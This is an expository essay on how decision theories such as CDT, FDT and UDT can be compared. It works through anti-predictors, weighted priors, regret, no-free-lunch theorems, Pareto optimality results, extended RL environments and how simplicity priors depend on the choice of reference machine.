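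A stricter standard ranks T above T′ if T's followers do at least as well in every problem of some class, and better in at least one. This standard needs no weights, but somebody has to choose the class, and a single anti-predictor can leave two theories unranked. One-boxers get $999,000 more than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge, so neither disposition ranks above the other in a class that contains both problems.

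Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* assigns different classes of problems to different theories. The class for updateless theories contains problems where payoffs depend on what the agent would do given any observation. The class for theories that update is narrower, containing only problems where payoffs depend on what she does given the observations she actually made. Counterfactual mugging, the best-known example for UDT, belongs only to the wider class, but so do No-mega and Revenge, which are cases against UDT.

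*How can we compare decision theories?* illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Any strategy that ever cooperates earns less than it could against someone who always defects. If the game is long enough, a strategy that opens by defecting earns less than it could against someone who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Every strategy either opens by defecting or cooperates at least once, so none is best against all opponents. The writer inferred that "better" makes sense only relative to a class of problems, presumably the ones we are likely to face, and asked whether anyone had a good formal account of what that means.

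### The weighted sum

"Likely" suggests probabilities. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives each problem a weight, requires the weights to add up to 1, and scores a theory by

V(T) = w₁U(T, 1) + w₂U(T, 2) + … + wₙU(T, n)

If the weights are someone's probabilities of facing each problem, they form a prior over environments, and V(T) is the expected utility of following T. An anti-predictor then affects V(T) in proportion to its probability times the difference it makes to the payoffs.

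We can't calculate the sum without choosing weights, and equal weights are also a choice. Equal weights depend on how we count problems. If we split Revenge into a version where the demon reads the agent's letters and a version where he talks to her friends, Revenge counts twice, and two-boxing's narrow lead becomes a large one. If there are infinitely many problems, no equal weights add up to 1.

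Readers of the 2010 post disagreed about what the weights are. One wanted the theory that is best under the true distribution of future histories, which we don't know but can try to approximate. Another answered that there is no true distribution, because probabilities depend on what somebody knows. On the second view, any ranking of theories also depends on what somebody knows, though people with similar information may still agree.

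Sjölander gets his weights from a population. He imagines imposing a theory on everyone, for example through education, and asks what their average utility would be. His equations describe how each person's circumstances and choices lead to an outcome, and he weights each outcome by how common that kind of person is. In the smoking lesion problem, imposing a theory would not change who has the lesion, so a theory that made people give up harmless smoking would only reduce their pleasure. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much the imposed theory affects the prediction. The method makes such assumptions explicit, but it accounts for anti-predictors only if someone includes them in the model in some proportion.

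### A small problem beside a large one

We can't always score each problem separately and then add up the scores, though the formula seems to allow it. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives a counterexample with two problems, Mini Newcomb and Bloody Revenge. The prizes in Mini Newcomb are $1 and $1,000. In Bloody Revenge, the prizes are $1 million and $1 billion, everyone takes both boxes, and the billion goes to people who would two-box in Mini Newcomb. The table gives the average payoff from each choice, assuming perfect predictions.

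| Chance of Bloody Revenge | One box in Mini Newcomb | Both boxes in Mini Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1 |
| 1 in 10 million | $1,000 | $101 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1,001 | $1,002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,010 | $10,011 |

The best choice changes when the chance of Bloody Revenge is about one in a million, although the agent sees the same two boxes and hears the same rules in every row. Anyone who says that FDT recommends one box in Mini Newcomb has therefore assumed that the chance is lower than this. The threshold is so low partly because utility is proportional to money here. An agent who valued the extra billion at only $1 million would switch at about one in a thousand.

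The example also complicates the formula, because a follower of FDT who knows the weights takes one box in Mini Newcomb under some weights and two under others. Her result in that problem therefore depends on the weight of the other problem. If her weights are right, she gets the larger figure in every row, and no two-boxer averages more. But if she thinks Bloody Revenge is impossible when its chance is one in 100,000, she takes one box and averages $1,010, while someone who two-boxes out of habit averages $10,011. FDT's advantage thus depends on how accurate its followers' prior is.

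### Worst cases and regret

Two other standards are meant to avoid weights, though both still need a list of problems. One ranks theories by the worst result their followers get in any problem. The other favours the theory with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what someone gets in a problem and what the best available alternative would have got there.

| Standard | Newcomb's problem and Revenge | Mini Newcomb and Bloody Revenge |
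|---|---|---|
| At least as good in both | Neither | Neither |
| Weighted sum | One-boxing if Revenge has a weight below 49.97% | One-boxing if Bloody Revenge has a weight below about 0.0001% |
| Best worst case | Tie at $1,000 | One-boxing, $1,000 against $1 |
| Smallest regret | Two-boxing, $999,000 against $1,000,000 | Two-boxing, $999 against $1 billion |

In the last column, the two standards give different verdicts, and neither verdict would change if we learned that the chance of Bloody Revenge was one in a trillion or 99%. Adding a problem can also change the verdicts. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes Newcomb's Apology, which reverses Revenge by giving the million to people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. If we add it to Newcomb's problem and Revenge, the largest regret is $1,000,000 for both dispositions, and two-boxing loses its lead.

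Avoiding weights is also harder than it looks. With only two dispositions and two problems, choosing the smaller maximum regret always gives the same answer as a sum with equal weights. Maximising the worst result also involves implicit weights if agents may randomise. Suppose an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem with probability x, and each predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to her chance of making the choice it rewards. She averages 1,000 + 999,000x in Newcomb's problem and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000x in Revenge. The lower of these averages is highest when the two are equal, at x = 1000/1999, where both are about $500,750. Every disposition has this same average across the two problems when Revenge has a weight of 999/1999, the weight at which one-boxing and two-boxing tie. Maximising the worst case thus amounts to preparing for the least favourable prior, and someone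 who does this needs a reason for giving that prior such a role.

One reason might be that the environment responds to what people do. A commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* imagined a player of paper, stone, scissors who hires two consultants. The first assumes that the opponent plays each option equally often, so no play is better than another. The second watches 100 games, counts 35 papers, 32 stones and 33 scissors, and recommends scissors. This works until the opponent notices and switches to stone. The commenter suggested randomising instead. If anti-predictors chose their rules after seeing which theory had become popular, past frequencies would be just as poor a guide to how much weight to give them.

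A compromise is to use a set of priors and maximise expected utility under the worst of them. Infra-Bayesian methods in machine learning do roughly this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to programs that learn from rewards, and includes Newcomb's problem among its settings. The choice of set then matters as much as the choice of a single prior did. If Revenge's weight can range from 1% to 40%, one-boxing has the higher worst-case average, $600,400 against $11,000. If the weight can range from 1% to 99%, two-boxing has the higher worst-case average by $10.

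### Greene's experiments

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes to test decision theories by experiment, much as pharmacists test drugs, and to measure how much agents obtain of what they value. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they have different experiments in mind. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act cannot cause, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies which theory people follow, and the predictor responds, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million and the others $1,000. Greene calls theories aimed at success in the second experiment "success-first".

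In these imaginary experiments, Greene requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and that the payoffs not refer to the theory the agents use. A demon who kills followers of CDT therefore does not count against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who takes a flu drug does not show that the drug is ineffective. Like the formal definition of fairness, the condition on payoffs does not exclude No-mega or the demon in Revenge.

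Greene suspects that no theory is best in every permitted experiment, and claims only that the rational act is the one that whichever theory does best in the experiment under study recommends. For agents with limited time and ability, Greene prefers the theory with the best weighted average of success over a stipulated set of problems, which is again a weighted sum. In a drug trial, the people who have the disease determine which cases matter, but decision theorists have no comparable group of agents known to face predictors.

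A prior can matter even without anti-predictors. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should follow the complete strategy she would have chosen with her initial probabilities, before she had any evidence. Suppose a Newcomb prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017, and the agent evaluates strategies by what they cause. Adopting a one-boxing strategy helps only if she is located before that moment. If the predictor is nearly perfect, she should take both boxes when her initial probability of being located before that moment is below about 0.001. Greene thinks such probabilities may be impossible to specify.

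### Expected utility under the problem's own prior

Demski answered MacAskill that a policy should be judged by its expected utility under the prior that defines the problem. His essay *Coherent Care* states this standard more exactly. A decision procedure is a function from an agent's beliefs and available acts to one of those acts. A decision problem is a function from a procedure to a utility, possibly with some randomness. Calculating the utility can involve running the procedure several times, as when Omega works out what the agent would do if the coin landed tails, but it must not involve reading the procedure's code. Roughly, a good procedure has high expected utility over a broad range of problems.

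Demski also wants problems to be calibrated, meaning that the beliefs given to the procedure match what happens in the problem. Under one version of this requirement, UDT identifies an optimal procedure for each problem, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. The problem does not supply the prior, so the agent's builder must choose one, and a prior that suits Newcomb's problem may be wrong for Revenge. CDT and EDT need only the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT", though a low one for agents who already have a prior. He can defend the theory against an anti-predictor by pointing out that an agent who never expected it was not calibrated, but this does not help the builder choose a prior.

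MacAskill objected that, by this standard, an agent should sometimes choose a sandwich she knows she likes less. Suppose her prior was that she prefers avocado to hummus, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argued that avocado still has the higher expected utility by her prior. Demski replied that the standard compares policies, and "choose whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected utility by the same prior than "choose avocado whatever happens". This answers the objection, because her payoff doesn't depend on what she would have eaten with different tastes. The best policy by her prior can require a different act from the one that is best by her later beliefs only when something in one situation depends on what she would do in another.

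### Acts, dispositions and designs

All these standards measure how well agents do. Many philosophers think this is the wrong test for a theory of rational action. On their view, such a theory is about which act is rational in a given situation, and which dispositions are worth having and how to design an agent are separate questions.

Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, argues for the separation with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Tom carries out his threats whatever the consequences, and everyone can see that he does. He straps on a bomb and threatens to kill himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe complies, then takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, which everyone can also see. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch causes Tom to threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat and the bomb goes off. Chappell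 thinks that Joe was wise to acquire the disposition and foolish to act on it. Similarly, he thinks that the two-boxer who supposedly envies the one-boxer's choice would really like to have the one-boxer's disposition when the prediction is made and then take both boxes.

MacAskill separates the question of which acts are right from the question of which decision procedure to run. He compares this to chess, where checkmate settles who has won but players rely on rules of thumb such as not bringing out the queen too early. He takes CDT and EDT to answer the first question and FDT to answer mainly the second, so he finds it odd to treat them as rivals. In Bomb, his main example against FDT, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion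 cases has left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left one. FDT recommends the left box. MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain of the payoffs should take the box with the better one, which is the right box.

The policy of taking the left box leads to death once in a trillion trillion times, while the policy of taking the right box nearly always costs $100. By Demski's standard, taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. This verdict depends heavily on which other beings the prior includes. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that the note comes from an anti-predictor who plants a bomb for exactly those people who would take the left box. Taking the right box is then the better policy for anyone who values her life at more than about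 $10 million. An agent could therefore accept Demski's standard and still agree with MacAskill about what to do.

People who judge acts separately can ignore anti-predictors when they ask what is rational. They don't need Revenge to answer the one-boxers' taunt, but they also can't cite two-boxers' wealth in Revenge as support for CDT. Anti-predictors become relevant again when they ask which disposition to acquire or what to build. MacAskill proposes to evaluate acts, characters and rules alike by their expected utility as CDT calculates it. On this view, defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is best to be a person who cooperates if the dilemma will recur or other people can judge one's character. The expected utility of a disposition is a weighted sum over the situations it might affect, so this proposal needs a prior too. MacAskill adds that the best procedure would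 not resemble any of the standard theories, since no human brain could carry out their calculations at every moment.

Defenders of the performance test deny that the questions are so separate. Greene finds it odd to count an agent's rationality as a further obstacle to her goals, alongside false beliefs and bad luck. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not set some of them against others. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that predictors who respond to what an agent would do in unrealised situations turn her decision into a game. The act that looks irrational is then like refusing to pay a blackmailer, which leaves the victim worse off at the time but makes blackmail less attractive. This explains why Joe wanted his disposition, which Chappell never disputed, but not why he should act on it once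 it has failed to deter Tom. Demski's argument does address that, but only for people who accept that Joe's earlier purposes still bind him.

According to *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, nothing remains to debate once we have said precisely what we want from a decision theory. This is nearly true if we score theories by worst case or by regret, because the ranking then follows by arithmetic from the list of problems and payoffs. But if we score them by a weighted sum, two people can agree on the formula and every payoff and still disagree about whether Revenge should get a weight of 1% or 60%.

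## No-free-lunch theorems for policies

If some policy did at least as well as its rivals in every environment, nobody would need to choose weights for the environments. Several theorems rule out such a policy. The best-known ones assume that every possibility has the same weight. A later theorem about policies uses no weights, and its proof involves neither Omega nor an anti-predictor.

### Even averages

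Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function, which gives each of finitely many points one of finitely many values. A program repeatedly picks a point, learns its value, and uses what it has learned to pick the next point. Wolpert and Macready proved that all such programs perform equally well after any number of steps, when performance is averaged evenly over every possible function. A program that climbs towards high values finds them no sooner, on average, than one that heads downhill or picks points at random. When every function has equal weight, an unvisited point is equally likely to have any value, whatever the program has found elsewhere, so no unvisited point is a better next choice than any other.

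The smallest example has two actions, A and B, which each pay 0 or 1. There are four possible reward tables.

| | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Table 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Table 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Table 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent who tosses a coin to choose between A and B also averages one half. The same tables can describe predictors. Let A be the disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, let B be the disposition to take both, and let a payment of 1 stand for the million. Table 3, which pays only A, is then Newcomb's predictor, and Table 2, which pays only B, is the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. Table 1 is a being who gives the million to nobody, and Table 4 is one who gives it to everybody. If all four are equally likely, the two dispositions have the same expected payoff, apart from the $1,000 that two-boxers get from the transparent box.

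Wolpert and Macready count only visits to new points, which matters when an agent can repeat an action. Suppose the table stays the same for two rounds. An agent who always picks A averages 1/2 in each round. An agent who tries A, sticks with it if rewarded and otherwise switches to B averages 1/2 in the first round and 3/4 in the second, even though the four tables have equal weight. All policies tie again only if we add environments in which the second reward can depend in any way on both actions. Each environment then has a first reward for each of the two actions and a second reward for each of the four pairs of actions, which makes 2⁶ = 64 environments. Weighting these evenly means assuming that a reward for A in the first round is no evidence that A will be rewarded again.

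Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) gives a similar example about learning. Someone tries to guess on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three and none right in one. So a rule that expects past patterns to continue does no better on average across the histories than one that expects them to break.

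### Uneven weights

In the four-table example, A has the higher expected reward exactly when Table 3 is more probable than Table 2. The tie therefore requires those two tables to be equally probable, whatever the probabilities of the others. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that all search programs tie if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally probable. A distribution chosen at random meets this condition with probability zero.

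A simplicity prior, which gives less weight to environments with longer descriptions, also breaks the tie. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves this using functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With a million points, at least one of these functions needs a description of about 19 bits, and this length grows as points are added. The description "1 at the first point" doesn't grow in this way, so the functions have different weights in a large enough search space. The resulting advantage for some programs may be small.

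Knowing that the weights are uneven is still not a reason to prefer A. Wolpert and Macready emphasise that the existence of structure in the world doesn't justify any particular program, because the program has to match the structure. They add that programs tie again when their results are averaged evenly over all possible sets of weights. In the example, for each set of weights that favours A, swapping the weights of Tables 2 and 3 gives a set that favours B by the same amount.

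Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this last step inconclusive, since weighting the sets of weights evenly also needs a justification. They also argue that even weights are far from neutral, because giving every possibility the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They think anyone who concludes from the theorems that all methods are equally good has to defend that assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert uses the even distribution as a tool for proving results and denies that the theorems are a reason to believe in it. The LessWrong user who gave Newcomb's problem and its inverse equal weight can't cite these theorems in support, because equal weights are one of the theorems' premises.

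It is also unclear what weighting evenly means. If all eight oatmeal histories are equally likely, then after two tasty mornings the chance of a third is 1/2. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz prefers to weight frequencies evenly. If zero, one, two and three tasty mornings are equally likely, the history with three tasty mornings has probability 1/4. Two tasty mornings followed by a bad one has probability 1/12, because it shares its 1/4 with two other histories. After two tasty mornings, the chance of a third is then

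(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

so the guesser learns from experience. A reply to Schurz, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this prior.

Experience also seems to count against equal weights. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) includes the standard result that, if all binary strings of a given length are equally likely, the chance that a string has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 20, that is about one in 524,000, yet ordinary computer files often shrink by thousands of bits when compressed.

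But we can't use past experience to choose a prior unless we already have some reason to think the past is a guide to the future. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an unknown function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18. We learn that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it takes 0 to 0. However, the function

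x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits the data equally well if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it takes 0 to 9. For every possible value at 0, exactly 19¹⁵ functions fit the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues then apply the same counting to whole problems. However many complete problems someone has seen, every possibility for the next one still fits equally many sequences of problems. So anyone who expects honest predictors to be more common than anti-predictors because they have been so far needs a prior that supports this inference. Anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow needs such a prior too, so this is not a special problem for defenders of FDT.

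People also rely on priors they can't write down. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of learning methods. Both test the methods on unseen data, but the first then uses the method that did best and the second uses the one that did worst. Under even weights, the two scientists do equally well on new cases. Nobody would follow the second scientist, although Wolpert says the prior that would justify the first is quite difficult to express mathematically. Similarly, the writer who thought Omega more likely than No-mega couldn't formally say why, though almost everybody agrees about the scientists, unlike about Omega.

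### Failure without weights

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose replacing the claim about averages with a weaker one. Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. This claim doesn't require assigning weights to situations, and it doesn't imply that all rules are equally good.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a version for forecasting that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any program that assigns a probability to the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. If the program first expects a 0 and then always expects the last digit to repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, ... The program is wrong every time, while a program that expects the digits to alternate, starting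 with 1, is always right.

Putnam's sequence resembles an anti-predictor because constructing it involves working out what the predictor it is meant to defeat will do. Once written down, though, the sequence is the same for all predictors and does not change in response to their predictions. For an agent whose acts affect what happens next, one can build an environment that punishes her without first simulating what she will do.

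### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider an agent who acts at each step, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from her environment. A history is the record of all acts, observations and rewards so far, and a policy assigns an act to every history. The reward at step t is multiplied by a discount γₜ, and the discounts have a finite sum. Γₖ is the sum of the discounts from step k onwards. A policy's value V in an environment is its expected total discounted reward divided by Γ₁, so it lies between 0 and 1.

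A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which are roughly those that a computer program could simulate. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that policy P is not Pareto optimal. Then some policy Q does at least as well as P in every environment and better in at least one.
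2. P and Q must therefore choose different acts after some history that an agent could reach by following either. Let h be the first such history, meaning the shortest, and let k be the step at which they part.
3. Build an environment M that supplies the observations and rewards recorded in h for the first k − 1 steps. If the agent's act at step k is the one P chooses, M pays 1 at that step and forever after. If she does anything else, it pays 0 forever.
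4. P and Q earn the same rewards before step k. From then on P earns 1 at every step and Q earns 0, so

V(P, M) − V(Q, M) = (γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + …)/Γ₁ = Γₖ/Γ₁

The difference is positive because Q beats P in some environment, which would be impossible if rewards from step k onwards didn't count. Q therefore does worse than P in M, which contradicts the first step of the argument. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the difference is 0.9^(k−1), which is 1 (the largest possible) when the policies first differ at step 1 and about 0.35 when they first differ at step 11.

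M only has to store one finite history and one act, so it is computable even if no program could follow P. Leike and Hutter point out that M needs only finitely many states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller classes of environment. M bases the agent's reward on the act she has already taken, so it makes no prediction.

Suppose that h ends with two boxes and a description of Omega, and that a follower of FDT then takes one box while a follower of CDT takes both. M need not contain Omega, only a device that records how many boxes the agent takes. One version of M rewards her forever if she takes one box, and another rewards her forever if she takes both. In either version, her act causes her reward. A follower of either theory who knew which version she was in would choose the rewarded act, so if she loses, it is because she had the wrong expectations about her environment.

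Like FDT, CDT therefore can't select a policy without a prior over environments, even for the most ordinary decisions. The computable environments include one where touching a hot stove brings lasting bliss, and an agent who keeps her hand away is relying on a prior that gives that environment little weight. If followers of CDT and FDT remember their own histories and share a prior containing only environments that respond to the acts performed, both can follow a policy that is best under that prior. A causalist can't object to FDT merely because it needs a prior, but he can still object that UDT's prior must predate the agent's observations, a drawback Demski conceded.

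The theorem shows that Pareto optimality is useless for choosing between policies, since it excludes none. It doesn't show that all policies are equally good. If the weights on environments make hot stoves sufficiently likely to hurt, keeping one's hand away from them ranks above touching them.

In forecasting, experience often corrects a bad prior quickly. Sterkenburg describes a method that takes a weighted average of many forecasting programs and shifts the weights towards those that do well. If forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the method's total loss exceeds that of any program in the average by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the program's initial weight. A program with an initial weight of one in a thousand can therefore be ahead of the method by at most ten bits, however long the sequence. An agent in M has no such protection,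 because she loses every later reward after a single wrong act.

### Acts performed and acts that would be performed

M responds to what the agent does, while No-mega responds to what she would do. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) formalizes both cases. In an ordinary environment, the agent's observations and rewards depend only on the history so far. In an extended environment, they may also depend on the agent herself, so the environment can simulate what she would do in histories that never happen.

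They show that two agents who always behave identically can fare differently in such an environment. The first agent always does a. The second also does a, but would do b after one particular history in which she had already done b. She never reaches that history, so an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart. In an extended environment, rewards can depend on what each agent would do there, so the first can receive a reward of 1 and the second 0.

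This also strengthens the argument for Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter's M can't start giving rewards until step k, when the policies first differ. An extended environment can simulate what the agent would do after h and start giving rewards at the first step. The difference in value is then always 1, however late the policies first differ, and even if they differ only in a history that neither agent could reach.

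To combine results from all these environments, Alexander and colleagues use

score = the sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × (total reward in μ)

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The sum covers computable extended environments in which the total reward always lies between −1 and 1. It adapts a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who weighted ordinary environments by simplicity because an even weighting would run into the no-free-lunch theorems. Predictors and anti-predictors both belong to the extended class, and each counts according to the length of its program.

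The formula cannot be computed exactly, so the experiments used particular environments. In one, called Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. It gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed one and gains 1 if it would not. Always pushing averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and never pushing averages +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test with five random seeds.

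| Player | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Never pushes | +0.50 |
| PPO | −0.24 |
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C | −0.50 |
| Always pushes | −0.50 |

All four algorithms lost points on average. Pushing the button earns an immediate reward, and nothing the algorithms observe connects their losses in rooms without a button to what they would do if there were one. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Bell and colleagues (2021) proved a related result, that algorithms which learn the value of each action may never settle on the best policy when rewards depend on the policy itself.

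An anti-predictor for Tempting Button would be easy to build. Suppose a second environment has the same button but reverses the payments in rooms without one, so that agents who would push gain 1 there. Always pushing then averages +1 and never pushing averages −1. If the second environment has a share q of the combined weight, always pushing averages −0.5 + 1.5q across the two environments and never pushing averages 0.5 − 1.5q. Always pushing is better than never pushing when q is above one third. The low scores in the table are a defect in the algorithms only if environments like Tempting Button are common enough.

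The same question arises about the "reality check", a remedy that Alexander and colleagues tested. An agent with this check examines whether it would have chosen the acts in its history. If not, it repeats its first act from then on. A real history always passes the check, so in ordinary environments the modified agent behaves as before. It behaves differently only when an environment simulates it in a history that it could never have reached.

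They tested the reality check on a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with added penalties. In one version, the agent lost points whenever it acted differently from how it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. A learning agent would usually have acted differently without those rewards, so the simulated agent detects the mismatch and freezes. From then on, the real agent can avoid the penalty by repeating its first choice in the penalized part of the game. Over 10,000 rounds, repeated with ten random seeds, the reality check significantly improved the performance of both DQN and PPO. It also helped both in a second version, which rewarded agents for acting as they would have if they learned half as fast.

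Alexander and colleagues don't claim that the reality check raises an agent's score over all extended environments. They point out that an environment could simulate the agent in an impossible history and punish it for freezing, which would make that environment an anti-predictor for the reality check. They call such environments "contrived and unnatural" and know of no natural-seeming one where the reality check generally does harm. But they also say that the score depends on the universal computer used to measure program length, and that nobody knows what makes one such computer more natural than another.

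## How a simplicity prior depends on the reference machine

Instead of weighting environments evenly, a simplicity prior gives an environment less weight the longer its description. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including predictors and anti-predictors. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and there is no one right language, so someone still has to choose the weights by choosing a language. That choice can change which policy comes out best.

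### Programs as descriptions

Descriptions are usually written as programs for a reference machine, a universal computer that can imitate any other computer given a suitable program. The description length of an object on machine U, written K_U, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U produce the object. A program of n bits has weight 2^(−n), the probability of generating it by tossing a coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

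In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used these weights to forecast sequences of 0s and 1s. As Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, define it, the prior probability of a finite string z is

M(z) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with z

The forecaster predicts the next digit by comparing M for the two possible continuations. After a hundred 1s, "print 1 forever" is still a short program, but a program that switches to 0 at this point must also specify when to switch. The forecaster therefore expects another 1.

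Now take two universal machines, U and V. Some fixed program, c bits long, makes U imitate V. If we put it in front of any program for V, we get a program for U that does the same thing, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every object x. The same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem: changing the machine alters description lengths by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on what we are describing.

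The constant can be enormous. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million random bits. On this machine, the string almost certainly has no short program and a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). Müller defines a "bad" machine that prints the string when given the program 0. When given 1 followed by any program, it runs that program on the ordinary machine. The bad machine is also universal, but the string's probability on it is more than one half. Sterkenburg points out that the difference between two machines can be as large as we like for any particular sequence. Choosing a machine is mathematically equivalent to choosing the weights directly.

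### Why forecasters can ignore the constant

A forecaster who uses such a bad machine still does well. She begins by expecting the million random bits. If the real sequence is something else, she soon sees a bit that doesn't fit, and the one-bit program loses all its weight. Every other program is only one bit longer than on the ordinary machine, so each starts with at least half the weight it would have there. Her total logarithmic loss is therefore at most one bit more than with the ordinary machine, however long the sequence.

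*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that someone who puts all existing scientific knowledge in front of a new sequence can nearly ignore that choice. This is slightly too strong, since Sterkenburg notes that the predictions of two machines need not converge on every sequence, but the bound on total loss always holds. Troiani and Murfet give an example of how little the constant can matter. When a forecaster learns a statistical model from n observations, Troiani and Murfet's upper bound on code length includes a term proportional to log n, with a coefficient that is ordinarily half the number of parameters. The length of the model's description in the machine's language stays fixed as n grows.

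For this reason, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field count as results only statements that are true for every universal machine. One such statement is that a forecaster who has seen enough 1s will expect another. The restriction is a minor limitation in forecasting, but under it a theory of action would contain very few recommendations.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method predicts well. The same family of priors can be defined without mentioning short programs, and the proof that the forecasts are reliable assumes only that every hypothesis in a broad class gets some positive weight. The theorems about prediction therefore don't support the claim that simpler environments are more likely, a claim needed to justify preferring one predictor to another on grounds of simplicity.

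### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from forecasting to action with an ideal agent called AIXI. In this setting, an environment takes the agent's acts as inputs and returns observations and rewards between 0 and 1. AIXI starts with a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)) on each environment μ and updates the weights on what it observes. It always chooses the act with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. No computer could do this calculation, but theorists use AIXI as a standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind that Hutter co-wrote, places this kind of universal agent at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

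Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which Alexander and colleagues adapted for extended environments, uses the same weights. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its values in all ordinary environments and lies between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

A forecaster sees the next digit whatever she predicted, so she can correct her mistakes, but an agent such as AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Although AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, it need not learn what other actions would have led to, and a false belief about an untried action can keep it from ever trying that action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*,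 which also proves that every policy is Pareto optimal, shows this with two specially constructed reference machines.

### The indifference prior

The first machine makes every policy optimal for an agent who cares only about her first m steps. Suppose she has two acts available at each step, 0 and 1. On this machine, every program begins with an m-bit key. The machine reads the key, then runs the rest of the program as the original machine would, except that it swaps the agent's two acts at every step where the key has a 1.

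Suppose m = 1 and the agent can either touch a stove or leave it alone. For every program in which touching the stove hurts, the rigged machine has two programs of equal length. The one with key 0 leaves the environment as it was, and the one with key 1 makes leaving the stove alone hurt instead. Both acts therefore have the same expected reward. With a longer lifetime, the agent may learn the first bits of the key from her burns, but all keys have equal weight, so she can't use those bits to predict the next one, and her two acts still have the same expected reward whatever she has seen.

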